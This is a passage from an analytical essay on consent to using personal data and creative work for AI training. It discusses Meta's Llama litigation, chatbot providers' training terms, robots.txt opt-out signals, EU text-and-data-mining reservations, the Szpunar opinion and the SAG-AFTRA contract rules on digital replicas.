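Pesch makes the most detailed case against the judgment. Pesch argues that it does not mention that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model that other companies can build on, so the court could hardly have assessed what might happen to the data. Pesch also thinks the judges gave too much weight to the DPC's short statement, which appeared the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. Two people who attended the hearing told Pesch that the judges had said Meta's plan would clearly break the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. In the written judgment, however, the court held that this rule covers only the deliberate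 linking of the same person's data.

The judges' change of mind is weak evidence of a mistake, since judges may reconsider after a hearing and one of the two witnesses was on the losing side. The criticism about Llama is stronger, because a court that does not ask what a model is for cannot say much about the consequences for the people in its training data.

The ruling also leaves open whether Meta could have asked users for consent. In The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*, Max Schrems argues that agreement from 10 per cent of Meta's estimated 400 million European users would be enough for a model to learn EU languages. Those 40 million people would supply a great deal of text. Asking may still have been possible even though noyb's own survey found little enthusiasm among German users, but Meta would have had to persuade people. Those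 who agreed also might not write like everyone else.

#### What happened afterwards

Meta began training on 27 May 2025. That same day, Hamburg's data protection authority cited the judgment in dropping the action against Meta in Germany that it had announced at the hearing. SOMI, a Dutch foundation, then asked a court in Schleswig to stop the training. On 12 August the court rejected the application as inadmissible because SOMI had known of Meta's plan since April and waited too long.

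The DPC decided one of noyb's June 2024 complaints on 16 March 2026, and noyb lists the case as lost. Meta has therefore won each of these disputes, but the two German courts ruled only on urgent requests to stop the training. noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) points out that a final decision would require a full trial.

### How chatbot providers treat conversations

People often tell a chatbot things they would never post. The Cologne court did not consider training on chatbot conversations, because the consumer organisation had limited its application to public posts. Pesch concludes from Meta's objection page that the company trains on users' interactions with its AI, public or not, unless the users object.

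Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, introduced training on conversations with its chatbot Claude for people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to allow or refuse this use of their data. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Either choice let them continue, and they could change the setting later.

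| | User allows training | User refuses |
|---|---|---|
| New chats and coding sessions | Anthropic may train on them | Anthropic does not train on them, with exceptions |
| Older chats | Covered only if the user resumes them | Not covered |
| Retention | Five years | 30 days |
| Chats the user deletes | Left out of future training | Left out of future training |

The new terms did not apply to Claude for Work, Government or Education, or to companies that use the model through its API. A later version of the privacy policy, from January 2026, allows some training even if users refuse. According to ConductAtlas' *No sale of personal data targeted advertising opt out*, Anthropic may still train on conversations that it has flagged for safety review or that users submit as feedback.

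This procedure is better than Meta's because Anthropic did not use finished conversations and did not treat users who ignored the pop-up as having agreed. But the switch in the pop-up was set to allow training by default, so a user in a hurry could accept without noticing it. Under the GDPR, a pre-set switch, like a pre-ticked box, does not count as consent. The difference in retention also matters, because a user who agrees to help improve a model also agrees to five years of storage.

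In 2025, OpenAI and Google also trained on consumers' conversations unless users turned this off, but excluded business customers by default. These arrangements may change again. In October 2026, ten companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the ICO that they would better explain their use of personal data and make users' rights easier to exercise, according to SC Media UK's *UK privacy watchdog secures AI company commitments on data protection*.

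Businesses get stricter default limits on the reuse of their data largely because they can negotiate and would otherwise switch providers. The sensitivity of the conversations does not explain the difference, since someone describing a divorce on a free account has at least as much to lose as a company drafting a press release.

### Private messages and AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks for their users, and an agent that sorts and answers email needs access to the user's inbox. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on data that such tools extracted from private messages. The companies have now promised the regulator not to do this. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion on both users and non-users, and says it does not comply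 with the GDPR.

Suppose the forum poster emails a friend about a second operation, and the friend has connected an AI agent to the inbox. The friend can consent to the use of what they wrote about themselves, but cannot waive the poster's rights. The poster probably does not know about the agent, and so has no chance to object.

The friend's freedom to share an email they receive does not give them authority to license it for training. The friend may read the email to a partner or ask an assistant to answer it, and few would say that the sender has to agree first. Letting an agent summarise the email is arguably similar, because the agent is helping the friend deal with their own correspondence, whereas training serves the company's purposes.

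Even if a company trains only on what its own user typed, that text can contain other people's personal data. If a user replies to a friend's post with "I'm so sorry the second operation didn't work", the reply reveals part of the friend's medical history.

This argument, taken to its extreme, would rule out training on any text that mentions another person. Consent cannot cover such mentions, but legitimate interests sometimes can, for instance when a public post names a friend in passing. Private messages are a much harder case because the writer expected only the recipient to read them.

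The same problem arises without an agent. On its September 2025 objection page, which Pesch reproduces, Meta promised not to train on private messages unless the user "or someone in the chat" shared them with Meta's AI. One member of a family group chat who asked the AI for a summary could therefore have released everyone's messages for training. The DPC did not name the companies that gave it commitments, so it is unclear whether this exception survives.

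The DPC's statement is not a formal decision, and a court might disagree with it. The DPC is also still discussing special category data with the companies, only some of which have promised not to train on it. But the statement matters to companies that planned to rely on their users' permission, because the DPC made no exception for cases where one party to the conversation had agreed.

### Quiet changes to terms

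The United States has no general equivalent of Article 6(4), but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. AiNews' *Anthropic privacy update* says it is unclear how actively the agency acts on this warning, which dates from the Biden administration.

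The principle predates generative AI. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold a reading programme called Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to share customers' data, rented it out anyway, and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In the settlement, it agreed to get customers' express consent before applying such a change to data it had already collected.

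The forum's 2024 change, which added AI training to old terms without telling former members, is the kind of change the FTC had in mind. Anthropic announced its change openly and did not apply it to finished conversations. However, the FTC's approach mainly protects people who received a promise. A company that had always reserved the right to do anything with its users' data would face little risk under it, whereas in Europe such a clause would not make every later purpose compatible with the original one.

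### What a valid request would contain

The forum's operator could write to the poster like this:

> In 2014 you posted 40 messages on our forum, including information about your health. We would like to use them to train a model that answers questions about living with Crohn's disease, and we would sell hospitals access to the model. We would first remove names, places, employers, dates and anything about other people. We would not use the model to imitate you. You can agree by pressing "Yes, train on my messages and health information". If you say no or do not reply, we will leave your messages out and your account will not change. You can withdraw your consent at any time with one click. We would then delete your messages from our training data, but we might not be able to remove their effect from a model we had already trained.

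The email would also have to identify the company and say how long it would keep the data. The button mentions health so that the consent is explicit, and the operator should keep a record of the answer. Naming one model and its buyers keeps the consent specific. The operator would have to ask again before training a model for insurers.

If the operator cannot reliably remove what the poster wrote about other people, it should leave those messages out.

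A radio station that wanted to use its archive would have to ask the presenter separately about training and about a synthetic voice, and accept different answers. It would also have to ensure that the presenter could refuse without losing work, which is harder for an employer to promise convincingly than for a forum.

Some of the forum's emails will bounce. The operator then has no consent from those members, and a bounced email is not a reason to assume they would have agreed.

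## Recording and honouring opt-outs

A developer that scrapes a forum usually cannot ask its members for permission, but it can check whether the site has opted out. Websites publish opt-outs in files and tags that software can read, and a developer honours them by leaving the material they cover out of its training data.

### From robots.txt to the crawler's decision

Scrapers fetch pages with a program called a crawler. Before it collects anything from a site, a well-behaved crawler requests robots.txt, a text file at the site's main address. The patients' forum might publish this one:

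```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /profiles/
```

GPTBot, one of OpenAI's crawlers, looks in the site's robots.txt file for a group of lines under its own name. It finds "Disallow: /", which covers every page on the site, and fetches none of them. A crawler that the file does not name follows the group marked with an asterisk, which blocks only the members' profiles, so it copies everything else, including the forum poster's forty messages. When two rules match the same page, the longer one applies, so a site can block a folder and still allow one page inside it.

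The file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. A site that wants more certainty can block known crawlers, but it has to recognise them first.

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) describes several other notices. A site can put a "noai" tag in the code of a single page, but a crawler has to download the page to find it. The TDM Reservation Protocol lets a site use a file, a tag or a header that the server sends with the page. Content Signals, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, add a line such as "ai-train=no" to robots.txt.

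A site that blocks crawlers by name has to know the name of every crawler it wants to block. Lawenda found that between 20 and 42 per cent of sites that opted out this way, depending on the country, named only one company's crawlers. Between 18 and 53 per cent blocked CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, a public archive of the web and a main source of training data. If a forum blocks GPTBot but not CCBot, its posts may still be used to train a model through the archive.

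On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single instruction to replace these lists. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the specification, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It keeps the existing format of robots.txt, but the first line names a use of the page where it would normally name a crawler:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

A participating company may still fetch the forum's pages for its search engine, but should not train on them. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, points out that the asterisk group does not count as a refusal of training, so a site owner who blocks every crawler today has expressed no preference about training. This could matter when a developer gets a copy of a page from somebody else, though not when a crawler obeys the block and never fetches the page.

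No company had started to honour the opt-out instruction when it was announced. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and says the company's older controls remain in place.

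The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has not approved the specification. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) notes that the IETF began its own work on the problem nearly two years earlier. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Meta has not committed to the signal. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive calls it "window dressing", because the four companies have not promised to stop buying from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. The criticism is fair, since an instruction that applies only to a company's own crawler does little if the company can get the same page from a supplier.

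Abu-Fadel also cites ScalePost, a firm that tracked more than 50 publishers' sites. Of roughly a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers in 30 days, 0.15 per cent were for robots.txt. This low share is weak evidence that the crawlers ignore the file, because a crawler can read it once and then fetch thousands of pages.

### The reservation of rights in EU law

In the EU, an opt-out can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company, copy it for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of digital material to generate information such as patterns and correlations. This permission does not apply if the rightholder, the person or company that owns the copyright or a related right, has expressly reserved this use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable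 means for material online. Lawyers call this a reservation of rights.

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify these reservations and comply with them.

Neither law specifies what an appropriate reservation looks like, and the five countries in Lawenda's study wrote different rules. Germany recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable. Poland also requires metadata, while Slovakia's text does not require any particular form. The European Commission consulted on a list of accepted formats in the winter of 2025–26 but had not published one by October. The technology industry is wary of such a list. In *Copyright & AI*, on an industry association's blog, Wham (2026) warns the Commission against requiring ineffective opt-outs and asks it to support international standards.

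Courts also disagree about whether an opt-out written in plain language is machine-readable. In *Kneschke v LAION*, a case about a training dataset, the Regional Court of Hamburg suggested in 2024 that it might be. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court called the question disputed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 and had not ruled by October. The District Court of Amsterdam found that a robots.txt file naming only certain AI crawlers was not a sufficient reservation of rights.

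If the forum poster had written "no AI training" under every message, the legal force of the notice would depend on this dispute. A modern language model can easily interpret the sentence, which is a good argument for counting it as a valid opt-out. But a crawler that follows simple rules would miss it, so the crawler's operator would have to run a language model over billions of pages to find such notices. A standard signal takes developers less computation to detect and is more reliable for rightholders, though the poster cannot add one to somebody else's website.

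Article 4 is an exception only to copyright. A developer that finds no reservation may copy the forum's messages under copyright law, but still needs a legal basis under the GDPR and an exception for the health data in them.

### The Szpunar opinion on training and retrieval

The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first case about generative AI. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, is suing Google over the chatbot Gemini. It relies on a separate right that press publishers have over the online use of their publications, rather than claiming copyright in its articles. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November 2026, proposes a solution to the judges before they decide the case.

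*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts the company's one example. In July 2023, one of its sites reported that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When somebody later asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a 25-metre pool and critics who feared for the animals, neither of which the article had mentioned.

#### Training

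Advocate General Szpunar advises the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the two questions about training. He sees no evidence that Google trained on these articles, and he does not consider training an "online use" of a press publication. He still discusses training, partly in provisional terms. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works.

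*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits that Szpunar places on this. The developer needs lawful access, so it may not collect from pirate libraries or get around technical barriers. It must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, along with Google-Extended, a name that sites can put in the file to refuse certain uses by Google. He would even accept a reservation in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

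To check whether a developer has complied, rightholders would rely on the summary of training data that the AI Act requires from providers. A summary may show that a developer used a particular news site, but a photographer is unlikely to learn from it whether one picture was in the dataset.

#### Retrieval

When somebody asks a question, the chatbot retrieves current pages from the web and composes an answer from them, without changing the model's weights. Google calls this grounding. Szpunar considers it an online use, so the publishers' right applies.

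Whether an answer infringes the right to control copying depends on whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by getting past a paywall, and on whether the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible measures against it. Anyone may repeat facts, and Szpunar thinks the dolphin summary probably did not infringe.

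Google also argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly allow chatbots to reuse them. Szpunar rejects this. The Directive allows mining unless someone objects, so a publisher that says nothing has permitted training, but by Szpunar's reasoning it has not permitted a chatbot to reproduce its articles in answers.

An opinion does not bind the Court, though the judges often follow one. They have begun deliberating and have not set a date for judgment. The case was still pending on 16 November, when Schrepel (2026) discussed it in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists it as under deliberation.

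Schrepel, who writes about competition law, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion and finds no source for 18 of them. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, but no competition authority has found that they can. Google's plans for the shared signal show why bargaining power matters. Kessler reports that Google will treat a refusal of training as a refusal of grounding in its Gemini apps too, unless the site explicitly allows Google-Extended. A publisher that overlooks this exception could lose readers by opting out, although its ranking in ordinary search results would not change.

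The opinion offers the forum poster very little. Even if patients had the same right as press publishers, it would protect their wording and not the facts. A chatbot could still retrieve the thread and tell an employer about the operation in different words. Only data protection law recognises the poster's interest in the facts themselves.

### Who sets the signals

The reservation of rights is supposed to express a rightholder's decision. Lawenda tested this by measuring who writes the signals. In October 2026, Lawenda tried to visit every domain under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German country codes that Common Crawl had recorded in its latest crawls, plus some earlier crawls for Poland, and reached 3,445,751 sites. Lawenda then compared their robots.txt files with the templates of known web platforms and looked for identical files on different sites.

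Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3 per cent, opted out of AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. Default settings of platforms and hosting companies produced 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 per cent of the Slovak ones, but only 15 to 20 per cent in the other three countries.

Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs come from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Between August and September 2026, it began adding a line to its customers' files that allows search and refuses training. Without that template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall to 0.84 per cent. The table shows that opt-out rates depend heavily on whether the site owner has to do anything.

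| Platform | Who has to act | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish online shops | The owner must act to allow AI crawlers | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops | The owner must act to change the refusal | 60–67% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | The owner must act to refuse | 0.3–2.1% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | The owner must act to refuse | 0.2% |

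Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. The name is a little misleading, because these platforms mostly refuse on their users' behalf. Refusing for users is easier to justify morally than consenting for them, because it leaves their rights as they were and any of them can change the setting. Consenting would waive rights that belong to someone else, which requires much more authority. Refusal can still hurt users, since a small shop whose platform blocks AI assistants may lose customers without knowing why.

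It is unsettled whether a default setting legally counts as the rightholder's own reservation of rights. In the LAION appeal, the Hamburg court attributed an image agency's reservation to the photographer because the photographer had licensed the agency by contract. A preselected setting that a shopkeeper has never seen is less directly tied to anyone's decision to reserve rights.

These figures come from Common Crawl's lists, which leave out many sites that block its crawler, so Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry. In that sample, 4.30 per cent of reachable sites opted out, against 2.94 per cent on the Slovak list, and platform defaults accounted for only 30 per cent of the opt-outs. The random sample is the better guide to Slovakia, and it makes the platforms look less dominant. However, 43 per cent of the files that seemed to belong to a single site looked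 as if software had generated them. Lawenda did not ask site owners whether they agreed with their settings, or check whether crawlers obeyed them.

Counting websites also understates how much text they withhold, because large sites opt out more often. Lawenda found that sites on a popularity ranking opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest. An earlier audit, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), found the same pattern in the domains behind three training datasets. According to Lawenda, it found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on 3.4 per cent of a random sample.

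### When the person controls neither the site nor the copyright

All of these signals come from website operators, but the law lets the work's rights holder decide whether to opt out. The person whose face or illness appears in the material may be neither the operator nor the rights holder.

Suppose a friend photographs a runner at a charity race, and the picture appears on the websites of a local newspaper, the running club, the charity and a photo-sharing service. Each site controls its own robots.txt, and the runner has no say over what those files contain. The runner also cannot make a reservation of rights, because the friend owns the copyright. The runner can use the GDPR's right to object, but only against a developer they know about.

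Assume that each site opts out with a probability of 0.3, that they decide independently, and that the developer honours every opt-out it finds. The chance that the developer excludes all four copies is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8 per cent.

In more than 99 cases out of 100, at least one copy remains available for training. A probability of 0.3 is also a high estimate. At the Czech rate of 3.82 per cent, the chance of complete exclusion falls to about two in a million. For the runner to have an even chance of complete exclusion, each site would need an 84 per cent probability of opting out.

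This result depends heavily on the assumption that the sites are independent. If all four used one platform whose default applied to them all, the chance of complete exclusion would rise to 30 per cent. Dependence on a platform is therefore not always bad for the people in the pictures, though in the other 70 per cent of cases all four copies would be open.

A developer could protect the runner far more often by recognising copies of the same image and applying one refusal to all of them. The chance that at least one of the four sites opts out is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. However, a single site's default would sometimes exclude a photograph that the friend is happy for anyone to use. A developer that wanted to respect the runner's own choice would need a way for the runner to make one.

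The forum poster has slightly more power than the runner, because people usually own the copyright in what they write if it is original enough. But the forum's operator writes the robots.txt file and could remove an opt-out without telling anyone. Similarly, the radio station decides what crawlers may do with the presenter's archive.

Guido Westkamp, a law professor, doubts that European law can easily close this gap. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Westkamp on The Freedom to Mine and Train AI Models*, 2026), Westkamp considers it "almost impossible" under the AI Act to develop counter-rights from people's personality interests. Westkamp also thinks the debate has concentrated on how long copies last during training, which reveals little about the interests at stake. The runner's case supports this, since the runner may care very much about what a model can do with their face but does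 not care whether a copy of the photograph existed for a day or a year.

### Whether refusal or permission should be the default

The economist Bartłomiej Biga defends an opt-out rule in *The Battle for Data* (2026), a policy brief that Meta funded. An opt-in rule would require developers to get a licence for every piece of content, which Biga considers a major barrier. An opt-out rule would let them work while rightholders keep some control.

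Biga admits that this is a trade-off, because easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for data owners. But Biga argues in the brief that countries with strict rules may lose the chance to build models suited to their own language and culture, and that copyright still protects creators against what a model produces.

The strongest part of this case concerns people who never answer. Much of the web consists of old product pages and abandoned blogs and forums. Many of the people who wrote this material would not mind its use in training, but a developer could not find them to ask. Judging by Lawenda's figures, even owners who are easy to reach rarely change an optional setting. An opt-in rule would therefore exclude much material that nobody objects to sharing, and the loss would matter more for smaller languages, which have less text available.

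Critics reply that the same inertia makes an opt-out almost worthless as a sign of what people want. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition on publishing standards, objects that the shared signal treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. If 98 per cent of sites express no preference, their owners may approve, may not know they can refuse, or may believe that refusing is pointless. Developers also know what they plan to do with the data and have lawyers and engineers, so it seems reasonable to expect them to ask, rather than to expect every patient on a forum to learn about crawlers.

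More than 60 per cent of Shoptet's shops refuse training because the platform preselected that setting, and about 1 per cent permit all uses. Both the 60 per cent figure and Squarespace's 0.2 per cent mostly reflect the platforms' defaults, so they are weak evidence of whether owners oppose or approve of AI training. Shoptet's setting was also only weeks old when Lawenda collected the data, so owners had had little time to change it.

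Since silence doesn't show whether someone consents, the default should depend on which mistake is worse. An opt-out rule leads developers to train on material whose owners would have refused, while an opt-in rule excludes material that people would gladly have given. Opt-out is probably the better default for a description of a kettle, because the author loses almost nothing if a model trains on it, but opt-in is better for a patients' forum, because the model might repeat something that identifies a patient.

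Biga's point about outputs also applies better to published works than to people. Copyright can stop a model from reproducing a journalist's article, but as the Szpunar opinion shows, it does not stop anyone from repeating facts. This supports an opt-out for ordinary published works and an opt-in for health data, intimate details and recognisable faces, wherever developers can tell them apart. Developers will make errors when sorting billions of pages, but they can recognise a website devoted to one disease.

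A service can also set no default and require an answer. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Lawenda considers this the best design for recording an informed choice, whereas a protective default reaches more sites. A prompt still goes to the domain owner, so the runner and the forum poster get no say. Hutiri and colleagues propose asking for permission when a model is about to produce an output, which would at least give the person concerned a chance to answer.

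### Consent assemblies

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking a "consent assembly" instead of each individual. It argues that companies often cannot ask each person, particularly when they want to reuse data they already hold. One person's data also reveals things about others, and nobody has time to become informed about every request. Organisers would randomly select members from the people affected by a use of data, so that the group resembles the whole population. The members would hear from different sides, discuss, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions.

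Kyi and colleagues base their speculative design on the citizens' assembly, which Ireland has used for questions such as same-sex marriage and abortion. They leave practical trials to later research, but cite a study in which participants negotiated their privacy preferences and reached agreement in 97.5 per cent of scenarios, in just over three minutes on average. This is encouraging about people's willingness to compromise, but settling a scenario with the other people in the room is much easier than deciding for thousands of strangers.

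An assembly would be good at examining what consent covers, which individuals do badly. Fifty members of the patients' forum could spend two weekends questioning the developer's engineers, which no single member would do before pressing a button. They could notice that a town and an operation date together identify somebody, and insist that the developer remove both. They could also consider messages about other patients, which no individual member can license.

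It is doubtful, however, that an assembly's approval would count as consent, because one person cannot waive another's claim. A residents' meeting can decide what to plant in the shared garden, but it cannot vote to let a stranger into one resident's flat. Likewise, approval of training by 45 of 50 members would not waive the rights of a patient who would have refused. A law binds people who voted against it because the legislature has authority, not because they agreed. An assembly would need a similar source of authority, and a company cannot create one by inviting some of its users to a meeting.

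Random selection can also miss the people with the most to lose. If 2 per cent of the forum's members were easy to identify from their messages, a random group of 50 would have about a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of them. Organisers could reserve places for these members, but would first have to find them. People who left the forum years ago would be hard to recruit.

Whoever organises the assembly could also steer it. A forum operator that hopes to sell a model would choose the experts, the question and perhaps the timing, and could cancel the assembly if the answer looked likely to be no. The developer would have to commit to the outcome in advance, and somebody else should run the selection.

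Under the GDPR, an assembly's vote could not replace a patient's explicit consent to the use of health data. It could still help with the balancing test for legitimate interests, because it would be better evidence of what members reasonably expect than a company's own assessment. It could also establish whether a forum has a norm about training, which is hard to establish from attitude surveys.

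The most promising role for an assembly is therefore to set the default and the conditions, while each person keeps the right to refuse. The forum's assembly might reject general-purpose models but approve a model that answers patients' questions, provided the operator removes identifying details and asks every member by email. It would also have to decide what happens to the messages of people who cannot be reached. For health data, the safest rule is to leave those messages out, even if most of those people would have agreed.

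## Writing performers' contracts that cover replicas and training

The radio presenter has no say over the station's robots.txt file, but can refuse to record until the station agrees to certain terms. A presenter who does this alone may lose the job. Film and television actors bargain over such terms together. In the United States, their union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the big studios and streaming services. The agreement that ended the 2023 actors' strike was their first to include rules on AI. It requires separate permission for making a digital replica and for each film that uses it, whereas website terms often ask for every permission at once.

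### Replicas and synthetic performers

A digital replica is a computer-made version of a specific performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), which contains the contract text, defines three kinds of replica. It also defines a "synthetic performer", a digital character that looks like a human actor but not like any identifiable one.

| Kind | Definition in 2023 | What the producer needed |
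|---|---|---|
| Employment-based replica | Made during a job on a film or programme, with the performer's physical participation, to show them in material they did not perform | Consent to make it and, for most new material, consent to use it |
| Independently created replica | Recognisable as a real performer, and playing a character in a film that has not hired that performer for the role | Written consent and a negotiated deal |
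| Background actor replica | Made with an extra's physical participation, to show the extra in a scene they did not appear in | The same consents as for an employment-based replica. The producer also could not use it to avoid hiring the extras the contract requires |
| Synthetic performer | Not recognisable as anyone, not voiced by a person, and in a role for which the producer has hired nobody | Notice to the union and a chance for it to bargain |

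The rules apply to voices as well as faces. A producer does not need consent for an independently created replica if the US First Amendment protects the use, as it may for satire or a biographical film.

Under the contract's rule on prompts, a producer who asks a generative model for a new character with, for example, a named actor's eyes needs that actor's consent if the eyes are recognisable in the result. The contract treats imitation separately from training, so this applies whether or not the model trained on the actor's films.

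### A "reasonably specific description"

A producer who wants to scan an actor must give 48 hours' notice, or tell the actor at hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The actor's consent must be "clear and conspicuous", and the actor must sign or initial it separately from the rest of the contract. A paragraph in bold type is not enough, according to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, which the union wrote for members after reaching the deal.

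Consent to the scan does not cover every use of the replica. Before using it in new material for the same film, the producer must normally obtain consent that includes a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". This contract term applies O'Neill's point that people consent to an action under some description. "The replica may appear in any scene" would surely be too vague, but "The replica will fall from the roof in the final episode and speak two lines" would probably be specific enough.

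The contract does not define "reasonably specific". The union told its members it was confident that an arbitrator would require real detail, but it had reason to sound confident when explaining the deal to them.

If the producer wants to use the replica in another film or another medium, it has to negotiate separately and obtain new consent. It cannot obtain this consent when it hires the actor, except for projects it has already identified, such as the three films of a trilogy, and it must describe the use in each of them. This exception does not apply to extras. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, adds that the producer also has to ask again before using the replica "in a different way" from the one the actor agreed to.

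The contract's list of exceptions is fairly long, though the union's FAQs describe them as "very limited". Producers do not need consent to change timing, pitch, clarity or costume, or to make changes that a particular market requires, such as removing talk of a plane crash from the version that airlines show. They also do not need it if the material remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded".

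Payment for a replica depends on the work it replaces. Suppose a producer hires an actor for one day at $1,500 and uses a replica for scenes that would have taken four more days. The producer owes another $6,000. It also owes residuals, the further payments actors receive when a film reaches new markets, if the actor would have earned them by performing in person. If the original fee covered those four days, the producer owes no extra fee. The producer itself estimates, in good faith, how many days the actor would have worked.

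The producer owns the replica but needs the performer's consent to use it. That consent continues after the performer's death unless the performer has limited it. If a producer breaks these rules, an arbitrator can award only money, so the performer cannot use the contract to have a scene removed.

### What the 2026 agreement changed

On 4 June 2026 SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a new agreement that runs until 30 June 2030. The union's magazine, *Summer 2026* (SAG-AFTRA, 2026), reports that 91.42 per cent of returned ballots were in favour. About 19 per cent of eligible members voted, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). In 2023, SAG-AFTRA reported 78.33 per cent in favour on a turnout of 38.15 per cent. The share of eligible members who voted for the deal therefore fell from roughly 30 per cent to roughly 17 per cent. Dalton writes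 that ratification was widely expected and that nobody had seriously threatened a strike, which probably explains much of the fall.

The changes to the rules on replicas appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Subject | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made without a scan | Not clearly covered | Counts as an employment-based replica |
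| Changes that keep to what was "scripted" | No limit on which script | Only a script the performer received by the last day they performed the scene |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Pay for an independently created replica | Open to negotiation | At least the day performer rate, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them |
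| Security | No specific term | Access only for people with a legitimate business need, and reasonable efforts to prevent copying |
| Transfer to another company | No specific term | The producer stays responsible unless the union approves the new owner's finances and that owner accepts the replica rules in writing |
| Strikes | Consent given before a strike remained valid | No use if consent is required and the performer could refuse to work |

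The first change closes a gap in the definitions. On a literal reading of the 2023 text, a replica that a producer built from ordinary footage of an actor was not employment-based, because the actor had not physically taken part in making it. It was not independently created either, because the producer had hired the actor for the role. The gap would have mattered more each year, now that a few seconds of audio can be enough to clone a voice.

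The change to "scripted" prevents a similar manoeuvre. Suppose an actor plays an official who turns down a bribe, and the producer later rewrites the scene so that the official takes it. Under the 2023 wording, the producer could alter the performance and argue that it matched the new script. The 2026 wording refers to the script the actor had when they played the scene, so the producer needs consent.

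The terms on transfer and strikes make the union's position more secure. In its 2024 bulletin, the union had told members that a company buying a replica would also take on the obligations attached to it. Under the new agreement, the union can check the buyer first and has 21 days to respond. The bulletin had also conceded that a producer could keep using a replica during a strike, to the extent that the performer had agreed beforehand.

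### Training and the duty to notify

If a studio wants an actor's replica to speak one new line in a sequel the actor was not hired for, it has to describe the use, obtain a signature and pay at least the rate for a day's work. If it instead licenses an AI company to train a video model on everything the actor has recorded for the studio, it has to write to the union and, if the union asks, meet to discuss the licence. The actor has no right to refuse this licence and may never hear about it.

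Even the duty to notify applies only when a producer grants a licence to an unaffiliated company, for compensation, to train a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public. A studio therefore does not have to give notice when it or a subsidiary trains the model, or when another company scrapes its trailers from the web without a licence. At the meeting, the two sides discuss "remuneration, if any", which leaves open whether performers will be paid.

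The 2023 text was weaker still, with the studios promising to meet the union regularly to discuss payment, again "if any", for recordings used to train systems that create synthetic performers. The contract gave performers no right to consent to the training of generative AI with their image, and the union confirms in its FAQs that it did not win one. Some summaries suggested otherwise, including one by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), which wrote that the deal protected this right.

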